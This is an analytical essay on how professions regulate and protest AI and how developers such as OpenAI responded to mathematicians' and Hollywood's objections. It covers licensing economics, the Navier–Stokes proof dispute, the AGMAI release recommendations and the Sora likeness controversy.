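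The suspicion about AI is similar. A profession can always point to an alarming case, such as a chatbot that invented a legal citation. The harm caused by restricting AI is much harder to see, because a patient who waits two months for a routine appointment does not make the news. The profession also claims that only its own members can judge the work, so it decides how good AI has to be and can raise the standard whenever a model meets it.

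Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, answers the suspicion of self-interest for mathematicians. He writes that when OpenAI announced ten proofs that had cost about $2,000 each in computing, it was presenting evidence about a product it sells. Science ordinarily requires someone independent of the producer to certify such evidence. Software can check the proofs, but not whether ten successes justify a general claim about the model. This is a good reason to pay some independent experts, but it doesn't show how many mathematicians a country needs, and a small panel of auditors might be enough.

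### What licensing does to wages, prices and quality

The best evidence on such rules comes from occupational licences, which about one in five employed Americans hold. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied jobs that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistant, which requires a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. They estimate that licensing a job raises its wages by 15 per cent and each worker's hours by 3 per cent, but cuts the number of workers by 29 per cent, so customers get roughly a quarter fewer hours of service.

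Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offset about 80 per cent of the rise in price, so licensing seems to have given them something of value. But the total benefit to workers and customers fell by about 12 per cent. Workers bore most of that loss, because higher wages covered only about 60 per cent of the cost of the extra training. If a new law exempts people already in the job, later entrants bear the training cost, which may be why established workers so often support licensing.

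Kleiner and Soltas warn that their main findings do not cover physicians, whom every state licenses. Customers seem to value a licence more in occupations that more states license, so the researchers extrapolate that licensing probably does more good than harm in occupations that every state licenses. But the dispute over AI in medicine is about how far the physician's licence should reach. The closest precedent is an earlier dispute about nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners' independence raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 per cent, with no evidence of an effect on quality or safety. Physicians earned less where nurse practitioners had more independence. An AI system has neither a nurse's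 training nor a licence to lose, so the finding about safety may not apply to it, but the finding about prices probably does.

Evidence on how licensing affects quality in other occupations is mixed. *Appendix C*, a table of studies compiled by the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, lists a positive effect for estate agents, measured by consumer complaints, but none for dentists, measured by dental health.

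Physicians also influence how many physicians there are. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) reports that the American population grew by 50 per cent from 1980 to 2025, while first-year places at conventional medical schools grew by 34 per cent, and that there are now 2.3 applicants for each place. Committees made up mainly of physicians decide whether a hospital may train more specialists. Professional interest is only part of the explanation. In 1981, a commission set up at Congress's request predicted a large surplus of doctors, and Congress then withdrew its subsidies to medical schools. Physicians have lost some of their control since the 1980s, and 27 states now let nurse practitioners work independently. Gottlieb and Nicholson list AI among the possible substitutes for doctors.

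### Why a mixed motive does not settle the question

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) examines laws on more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020 for evidence of both motives. States licensed jobs earlier and more widely when mistakes could seriously harm customers, as the public-interest explanation predicts. They were also more likely to regulate a job when immigration brought in more competitors. In the nine major occupations studied, the founding of a state professional association raised the chance of regulation by more than 20 percentage points within five years. AI is also a new competitor. If the same pattern holds, professions will ask for more protection whether or not AI is dangerous.

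Either motive can lead professionals to support a good rule, and whether a rule is justified depends on its effects. Suppose plumbers campaign for a law against lead pipes because replacing them would bring in years of work. The law is still a good one, since the pipes are poisonous. Conversely, a doctor who sincerely wants to protect patients may support a form of review that adds more errors than it removes.

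A profession's motives still matter. Outsiders often have to rely on its claims about quality, and they should ask for more evidence when its members gain financially from those claims. Self-interest also helps predict where a rule will go too far. In Carollo and colleagues' model, an organised profession can obtain more regulation than is good for the public even when some regulation is justified. States often replaced milder rules with licensing requirements but seldom repealed those requirements.

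### Four tests

Four questions help identify which part of a limit serves only the profession. The table applies them to four limits: journals' refusal to accept AI authors, the screenwriters' rule that an AI draft cannot reduce a writer's pay, the World Medical Association's rule that a physician must review every AI output, and the Leiden drafters' suggestion that people describe the central arguments of a machine's proof.

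| Test | Journals | Screenwriters | Physicians | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind members? | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Does it relax when AI performs well? | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Would it stand if jobs were safe? | Yes | In part | In part | Yes |
| Does it help people who cannot afford a professional? | No effect | No effect | Often the reverse | Little effect |

Journals' ban on AI authors restricts researchers themselves, but only slightly, since few of them want to list a chatbot as a co-author. The screenwriters' rule restricts studios. The physicians' rule gives physicians extra work, but it also stops everyone else from using AI in patients' care without them. Mathematicians restrict themselves partly because they have no power to restrict anyone else, so judging professions by whether their limits apply to their own members makes those with little power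 look better than they should.

A limit on AI that stays fixed as the technology improves is suspect only if its defenders justify it by AI's mistakes. Editors want somebody who can answer for a paper, and screenwriters want to be paid, so a better model gives neither group a reason to relax its limits. Physicians do argue from errors, yet the World Medical Association's wording makes no exception for a system that has proved more accurate than a doctor. Radiology societies have left room for such an exception. The Leiden drafters say their text reflects the technology of May 2026, which leaves room to revise it.

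Nobody can observe how professionals would act if all jobs were safe, but some people already have little to lose. The Leiden Declaration's signatories include retired professors, whose support cannot be explained by fear for their own jobs. The screenwriters' pay rule would lose much of its point if every writer had a guaranteed income, though the right to refuse to use AI might still matter. American physicians already have fairly safe jobs, since patients in 15 large cities wait an average of 31 days for an appointment, ten days longer than in 2004. Their associations must therefore have another reason for insisting on review, such as concern for patients, high pay or the habit of being in charge.

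The test about people who cannot afford a professional counts most heavily against the physicians' rule. Someone with no doctor is choosing between AI and no care, and Utah's chatbot renews a prescription for $4. Requiring a physician to review every renewal adds cost or delay, which is justified only if the review prevents enough harm. The other three limits have little effect on such people. An amateur film-maker can use a chatbot because no union contract binds her, an author can use AI instead of a paid editor if he discloses it, and anyone may rely on a verified theorem that no journal has published.

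### What members say and what they do

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 American physicians between 15 January and 2 February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72 per cent used AI in their practice, up from 38 per cent in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives 81 per cent, but that figure also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

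The doctors' use of AI mostly respects the line their associations have drawn. The most common task was summarising research, at 39 per cent, while 17 per cent used AI to help with diagnosis. Seven in ten were very or somewhat concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, but only 28 per cent had that concern about themselves. Nearly half said they would never, or only rarely, want patients to use AI to interpret pathology or radiology results. This limit could protect patients, who may well miss errors that a doctor would catch, but it could also protect doctors' business, because patients who read their own results with AI may not book an appointment.

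The physicians also ranked seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of using it. Clear rules on liability came first, and disclosing AI use to patients came last. The ranking looks self-interested, although the question was about what would persuade doctors, not what patients need.

Journalists use AI despite serious misgivings. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reports a broadly representative survey of 1,004 British journalists, conducted from August to November 2024. It found that 56 per cent used AI for work at least weekly, yet 62 per cent saw it as a large or very large threat to journalism and only 15 per cent as a large or very large opportunity. Sixty per cent were extremely concerned about its effect on public trust. They used it mostly for transcription, translation and copy-editing,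 and one in ten used it at least monthly to write first drafts. The figures on use are probably too low for 2026.

Journalists may also hide some of their use of AI. Story research ranked fourth among the uses they reported in their own work, but eighth among those they saw at their news outlets. The researchers suggest that some people may not feel comfortable telling colleagues about this use.

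Published papers show what researchers did, so they are better evidence of researchers' conduct than questionnaire answers. The gap between rules and conduct is widest among researchers. Many recent papers were written with help from AI, but outside mathematics far fewer include a disclosure. An author who hides substantial help from AI usually breaks a professional rule, while a physician who uses AI to summarise a study breaks none.

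### Disagreement inside the professions

All sixteen people who wrote the Leiden Declaration worked at universities in Europe or the United States. They took comments from many other mathematicians, and Harris reports in Silicon Reckoner (2026) that the drafters' relations to AI were extremely varied. Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University, one of the drafters, told Gizmodo that it had not been easy to agree on a text. Mathematicians elsewhere had less chance to take part in the debate that followed. Ila Varma of the University of Toronto, who helped launch a petition to boycott July's International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, told Coda Story that AI companies had received invitations while most African mathematicians who tried to attend could not get visas.

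Some early-career mathematicians want to go further than their seniors. Max Weinreich, an assistant professor at the City University of New York, argues that mathematicians should not use AI at all and should oppose its development. Harris sees growing resistance of this kind, especially among young mathematicians. They may have more to lose, because they still have to earn a reputation by solving problems.

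Within a profession, use of AI and concern about it can vary with age and seniority. Among British journalists, 42 per cent of those under 30 used AI at least weekly, compared with 29 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Eighteen per cent of the most senior managers used it daily, three times the share among journalists with limited editorial responsibility. The people who write newsroom rules on AI may therefore be keener on it than those who have to follow them. In medicine, 35 per cent of physicians in their first ten years of practice were worried about losing their own skills, compared with 21 per cent of those with more than 30 years in practice.

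Terence Tao signed the Fields medallists' declaration and uses AI in his own research. He refers journalists to a document about his views on AI that his Claude assistant maintains. His use of AI is consistent with the declaration, since the medallists object to the companies' race to solve problems and not to the tools, but his position is far from Weinreich's. One researcher told Coda Story anonymously that "the social pressure to agree with Terry Tao is really strong." Tao's document says that his influence on the discussion should diminish as others step up.

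Bachman objects to the Leiden Declaration from the opposite side. He shares its values but thinks its recommendations mainly preserve the culture of mathematics, the habits that grew up around those values. His best example is citation. Mathematicians cite the results a proof uses directly, but not the results those depend on. If an AI system builds on a person's theorem and another AI proof builds on the result, the second proof will cite only the first, and the person gets no credit. The declaration asks authors to look for uncredited sources, which would help with the first proof but not the second.

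Bachman, unlike the drafters, would accept some loss of credit in exchange for faster progress, and he wants mathematicians to devise new forms of recognition. His distinction between culture and values is useful but hard to apply, because the habit of citing people also gives young mathematicians a reason to publish an idea instead of keeping it to themselves.

Signatories read the Declaration very differently. In comments beside their names, Likun Xie of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics writes that AI can genuinely help mathematicians, and asks for disclosure when it suggests a proof idea; Tom Brown of Simon Fraser University repeats a comparison of language models to strip mining; and Troy Kaighin Astarte of Swansea University mentions having written a motion on resisting AI for a university union branch. Geordie Williamson signed while rejecting human-only authorship. So the number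 of signatures does not show how many mathematicians support any particular recommendation.

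## How AI developers have responded

Professions can make rules for their own members, but many of their complaints are about companies that don't have to follow those rules. AI developers usually respond to protests in some way, but a response is weak evidence that the protest changed anything.

A profession has fully influenced a developer if the developer made a change it would not otherwise have made, cited the profession's objection as its reason, gave up something of value, kept to the change, and met the profession's main demand, not only minor ones. Suppose illustrators ask a company to stop training on their pictures. If the company apologises and opens a complaints desk, it has responded without meeting the demand. If it drops a feature that few customers used, it has given up nothing of value. If it stops training on the pictures for a month, it may only have been waiting for the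 criticism to die down.

The hardest part is telling what a company would otherwise have done, because lawsuits, rivals and customers also push it to change. Its stated reason helps somewhat, but it may credit its critics to look responsive, or not mention them on its lawyers' advice. The standard will therefore miss some real influence, but a looser one would count nearly every press release as evidence of influence.

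### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since Jean Leray's work in 1934, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite.

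OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work in unusual detail. On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and they set their new model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents, copies of the model working together, first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that they told reporters about the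 proof on a press call before anyone outside the company could read it. OpenAI then posted the paper and the Lean files.

Quanta Magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced results with Levent Alpöge twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Alpöge is the Anthropic mathematician who later posted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The two had solved the Euler question in the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American.

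Despite OpenAI's denial, the two accounts partly agree. OpenAI accepts that it began work after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, or looked up specific user data to solve the problem. But the two men had used OpenAI's products, and the company could not rule out that de-identified data from that use had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

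OpenAI also argued that the proofs differ significantly, and that its own Euler result needed no outside force. That is good evidence that it did not copy the pair's Euler proof, but weaker evidence about Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's proof does use a force. The official statement of the problem allows a force in a disproof, though, so a system given only that statement could also have used one. Outsiders cannot determine what the rumour contributed beyond the decision to start.

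Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied trying to deprive Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark he had made in private talks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI publicly recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

The Fields medallists published their declaration three days later, and other protests followed. On 16 September, forty-two Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president (*Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI*, 2026).

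Students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) organised a two-day "Mathathon" sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI, according to LAist's *Caltech students organized a 'Mathathon' sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). After critics published an open letter against the sponsorship, OpenAI withdrew and Anthropic stayed. A company gives up very little by not sponsoring a student competition, so OpenAI's withdrawal would be a poor example of influence even if the letter were the only reason for it. The episode does show that the same protest can sway one developer and not another. At the time, mathematicians were criticising OpenAI far more than Anthropic.

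### The advisory group

By 21 September OpenAI's new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had not yet published most of the solutions and wanted advice on how to do so. It had approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead and invite others to join.

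The group has nine members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They take no payment, publish their recommendations, and offer them to any company whose models are likely to matter to mathematics. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its members include both Hairer, who had signed the medallists' declaration, and Gowers, who had refused to sign it.

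The announcement set off a lot of suspicion, which Hairer (2026) tried to answer the next day in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. He wrote that OpenAI had not contacted all nine members, that nobody else took part in their conversations, and that they had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He conceded that nine people could not represent the whole field, that AI companies were free to ignore them, and that the companies would try to use whatever the group said to their own advantage.

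His reasons for joining were partly tactical. OpenAI could easily have portrayed mathematicians who refused to talk as out-of-touch Luddites, and mathematicians who had complained about poor scholarship would have looked odd if they had declined to explain how to do better. Jérôme Buzzi, commenting on the post, doubted that the companies lacked advice, since they could have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had cared to. He was probably right, since OpenAI did employ mathematicians. But unlike advice from a company's own staff, which stays inside the company, a published list lets everyone else compare the company's conduct with it.

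Hairer also supplies the best evidence that the medallists' declaration had some effect, because he traces the group's origin to OpenAI's response to it. In its announcement, OpenAI instead attributes the group to the model's progress, which had surprised the company's mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to prepare the field. Both accounts may be true. OpenAI gave up choosing the members of its own advisory board and held back a large number of results while it waited for advice, at some risk that a rival would publish first. In August it had published ten results without any such consultation.

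### The recommendations of 29 September

AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. Assuming that developers will continue anyway, it asks them to release significant results as soon as possible and to pay for the work of understanding any result that no person yet understands. It also asks that mathematicians, not developers, direct that work.

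The group wants papers that a mathematician fully understands to follow the ordinary customs of a preprint, peer review and talks. Most of its detailed advice concerns papers that nobody understands. It advises the developer to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the ideas independently. The developer should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, deposit the paper in an archive that no developer controls, and formalise the proof where possible.

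It should also publish which model it used, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. If it releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. Readers need the number of failures to interpret the successes. Solving 372 problems is a success rate of about 74% if the model tried 500, but about 2% if it tried 20,000.

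### What OpenAI released in October

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Within a day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from it. Hardly anyone had read the rest by then, so the three withdrawals don't show how many errors remained. A complete Lean proof would have exposed this kind of mistake before publication.

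On 7 October, the Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September, called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). It accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central request, to stop testing problems on internal models.

The accusation is fair about the testing but not about the release, because the group had also asked developers to publish the results they already had as soon as possible. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated 18 September, before the group existed, so OpenAI had at least some of this work when the advice arrived. Keeping it secret would also have gone against the recommendations. The stronger complaint is about how OpenAI published the results. If it had released 40 a month with proper introductions, specialists would have had some chance of keeping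 up.

OpenAI then pledged $5 million to the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026), published on 16 October, presents the pledge as a reply to the protests. Spread over the 372 problems, the money comes to about $13,400 each, which would pay an American postdoctoral researcher for two or three months. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes alone. Still, $5 million is more than many mathematics departments could raise for the purpose, and the foundation, which has its own procedures for awarding grants, is the sort of body the group had in mind.

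The next release, on 26 October, was quite different. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announces three results. One concerns the Kakeya conjecture in harmonic analysis and how waves concentrate. Another refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a certain logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve. The third concerns the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to understand the results. The shepherds advised a separate release plan for each result. OpenAI said its process was evolving "in response to feedback from the associated academic communities", so this time it did give the objections as its reason.

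By the next morning, the advisory group had demanded that OpenAI immediately release a result it was holding back, in a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). The group respected the scientists whom OpenAI had asked to lead the work, but thought everyone should have the same access. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean formalisation, which by OpenAI's own account was now complete.

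The quoted passage does not name the result, but the reference to scientists leading the work suggests it was one of the three announced on 26 October. OpenAI published one of these, its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a Lean proof that day (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026), so the demand more probably concerned the result in harmonic analysis or the one in physics.

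The dispute shows how two sensible recommendations can conflict. The group wanted proofs formalised, but it had also written that a developer should not wait for formalisation if the delay became unacceptable, and should instead state how far the formalisation had got. Giving a few chosen experts advance access probably helped produce better explanations, but it also gave them a head start on their colleagues in the most important work in their field, and let OpenAI decide who got it.

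### Recommendations and conduct compared

The table sets the group's main recommendations beside what OpenAI did between September and the end of November.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Continued to announce new results, with no commitment to stop | Not met |
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Credited earlier work in places, but outsiders would need specialists in every field to check 722 manuscripts | Unclear |
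| Write conventional, readable papers | Calegari judged the October papers to be very badly written, and OpenAI itself called the later ones raw data | Mostly not met |
| Use an archive that no developer controls | Used its own GitHub repository, which does record changes and withdrawals | Not met |
| Publish prompts, time and cost | Gave the time, the amount of text generated and a rough cost for Navier–Stokes, but not the prompts in its announcement | Partly met, before the advice |
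| Formalise proofs | Released complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the 372 results | Partly met |
| Explain the choice of problems and report failures | Explained the choice for Navier–Stokes, but gave no full count of failures there | Mostly not met |
| Pay for understanding through independent bodies | Pledged $5 million to the Simons Foundation | Partly met |

Some of the partial successes were not the group's doing. Three weeks before the recommendations, OpenAI formalised the Navier–Stokes proof and described how it had found it, probably because a Lean proof is the quickest way to convince sceptics and a description of 10,000 agents at work advertises the system. The group more likely influenced the pledge and the shepherds, since both came after the criticism and neither had an obvious precedent in OpenAI's earlier practice.

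The archive is a more telling failure than the bad writing. A model may be unable to write a good paper, as the group acknowledged, but nothing technical stops a company from depositing files elsewhere. An independent archive would give each paper a permanent identifier and prevent OpenAI from quietly altering the record. OpenAI logged its three withdrawals openly, but readers have to trust it to do so next time.

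How far OpenAI fell short depends on which demand is treated as central. It met no part of the request to stop testing, though the group's survey does not show how many mathematicians wanted this, because it asked how developers should release results, not whether they should look for them. OpenAI has begun to meet the demand that people come to understand what the machines have proved, with a modest sum of money and a procedure that its own advisers disputed within a day.

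### Anthropic, Google and the pace of results

Anthropic and Google had also reported mathematical advances by early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The group addressed its advice to them as much as to OpenAI, but neither company is known to have committed to following it.

Anthropic continued testing. It published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core discovery, by an internal Anthropic model, to 16 October, 17 days after the recommendations. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came with a complete formalisation and a mathematician's name, which is more than OpenAI offered for most of its results. But it was published as a short note and a Lean file too long for anyone to read, which is hardly a conventional paper. Anthropic attracted less protest than OpenAI,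 perhaps because it released fewer results at a time, or because its best-known mathematician had been on the other side of the Navier–Stokes quarrel.

The pace did not slow after the protests, so mathematicians got no extra time to digest the results. OpenAI announced ten results in August and 372 in early October. Its later announcements were smaller but addressed problems at least as famous, and by late November the two companies were publishing proofs of the same conjecture within hours of each other.

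On 15 November, OpenAI launched a science blog which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026), will also cover how researchers check their work and where a method falls short. This might eventually meet the request to report failures, though OpenAI will choose what appears there.

A day later, OpenAI expanded its free ChatGPT programme for researchers from the 100,000 places it had announced to as many as 200,000. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI promises that, by default, it will not train on data shared through the programme. That promise matters more after the Navier–Stokes dispute, which gave researchers a reason to worry about putting unpublished ideas into a developer's tools. But the programme began in July, before the dispute, and OpenAI gains future customers from it. The grants are also for ChatGPT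 Plus, which anyone can buy, so they do little about the unreleased models the group objected to.

### Performers, studios and Sora

A year earlier, performers and rights holders had won more from OpenAI, and faster. On 30 September 2025 the company released Sora 2, a model that generates short videos with sound from written descriptions, and an app for sharing them. Its policy let users depict living people only if those people had opted in, but let them use fictional characters unless the owners opted out. The app quickly filled with familiar cartoon characters in scenes their owners had never approved.

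On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on his blog that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people, and could refuse to have them used. Three days later the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, demanded immediate and decisive action and said that OpenAI, not the studios, was responsible for preventing infringement. In mid-October OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request.

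The actor Bryan Cranston had meanwhile found that Sora could reproduce his voice and face although he had never opted in, and he took this to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would give people a federal right over digital copies of themselves.

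This comes closer to the full standard than anything in mathematics. OpenAI named the people who had objected. It changed its approach even though famous characters were a large part of the app's early appeal, and many users complained when their prompts stopped working. The new approach also lasted long enough to shape its business. In December OpenAI and Disney announced a licence covering more than 200 characters, which OpenAI would have had less reason to negotiate if it had meant to go back to using characters without asking.

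OpenAI's policy had required performers' consent from the start, so Cranston won better enforcement of an existing rule. The studios won a larger change, from an opt-out policy to something close to opt-in. Neither change affected training. Studios could keep their characters out of users' videos, but OpenAI did not commit to removing their films from the training data or to asking before using more. The Sora changes met most of what the performers had asked for, but they would count as minor when measured against the central demand of the Statement on AI Training.

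### Doctronic and Utah's physicians

Doctronic, a start-up whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah, already had its waiver when the state's medical board objected, so the physicians were asking officials to undo something under way.

The state refused to suspend the pilot, the board's main request, but it made or negotiated the smaller changes that followed. Doctronic does not seem to have offered any of them in response to the board. By the standard used here, Utah's physicians had some influence on the regulator and hardly any on the developer.

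### Where the leverage came from

The law explains most of the difference between how AI developers have responded to Hollywood and to mathematicians. A studio that owns a character can sue a company that reproduces it, and Disney and Universal had already sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025. Several American states, including California, also let people sue over unauthorized commercial use of their likeness. OpenAI's lawyers therefore had good reason to take Hollywood's complaints seriously, whatever the company thought of the arguments. Mathematicians have no grounds to sue when an AI settles their conjectures, because nobody owns an open problem and copyright protects the wording of a proof but not its ideas.

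In Utah, by contrast, the state could waive physicians' exclusive right to prescribe. Doctronic therefore needed the agreement of an office of AI policy and a few doctors on its own staff, but not of the medical profession.

Data gave the studios a second source of leverage, because a developer that wants to license famous characters has to stay on good terms with their owners. Mathematicians have much less to withhold. Their published papers are already in the training data, and developers can use a proof checker to verify new proofs without asking any mathematicians. Mathematicians can still withhold unpublished work by choosing which company's tools they use. Biologists have more leverage than mathematicians. In a project that OpenAI described in November, thousands of agents analysed data on millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, but the data came from earlier experiments, and scientists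 still need to test the mechanisms that the agents proposed.

Refusing to work with AI developers may be mathematicians' strongest form of pressure. OpenAI employs mathematicians, and it relied on outside experts to make sense of its October results. If no one in harmonic analysis had agreed to be a shepherd, OpenAI would have had a correct proof with nobody to explain why it mattered. The AHM tried to use this dependence when it called on mathematicians to stop working with the company. Such a boycott needs nearly everyone in a field to join, because OpenAI needs only a few willing experts for each result. The musicians' union could enforce its recording ban in 1942 because almost every important player was already a member. Mathematicians have no such organisation, and a postdoc with no job lined up would find an offer from OpenAI hard to refuse.

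The remaining source of pressure is companies' reputations, and mathematicians seem to have won most of their concessions this way. It works best on problems a company can easily fix. OpenAI corrected its claim in August that there had been no progress on certain problems for a decade, and pledged $5 million within about a week of the October protests. Pressure works much less well to discourage companies from solving famous problems, because doing so brings them far more admiration than criticism. OpenAI presented the Navier–Stokes proof as a way to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and most people who heard about the proof had never heard of the Leiden Declaration.

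Competition weakens the pressure further. OpenAI attempted the prize problems because it had heard that somebody else had solved two of them. If it had stopped testing its models on open problems, as the advisory group asked, Anthropic would still have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month, and OpenAI would have lost the credit without giving mathematicians any more time. The request made sense only if all the leading developers accepted it, and the group had no way to get them to agree.
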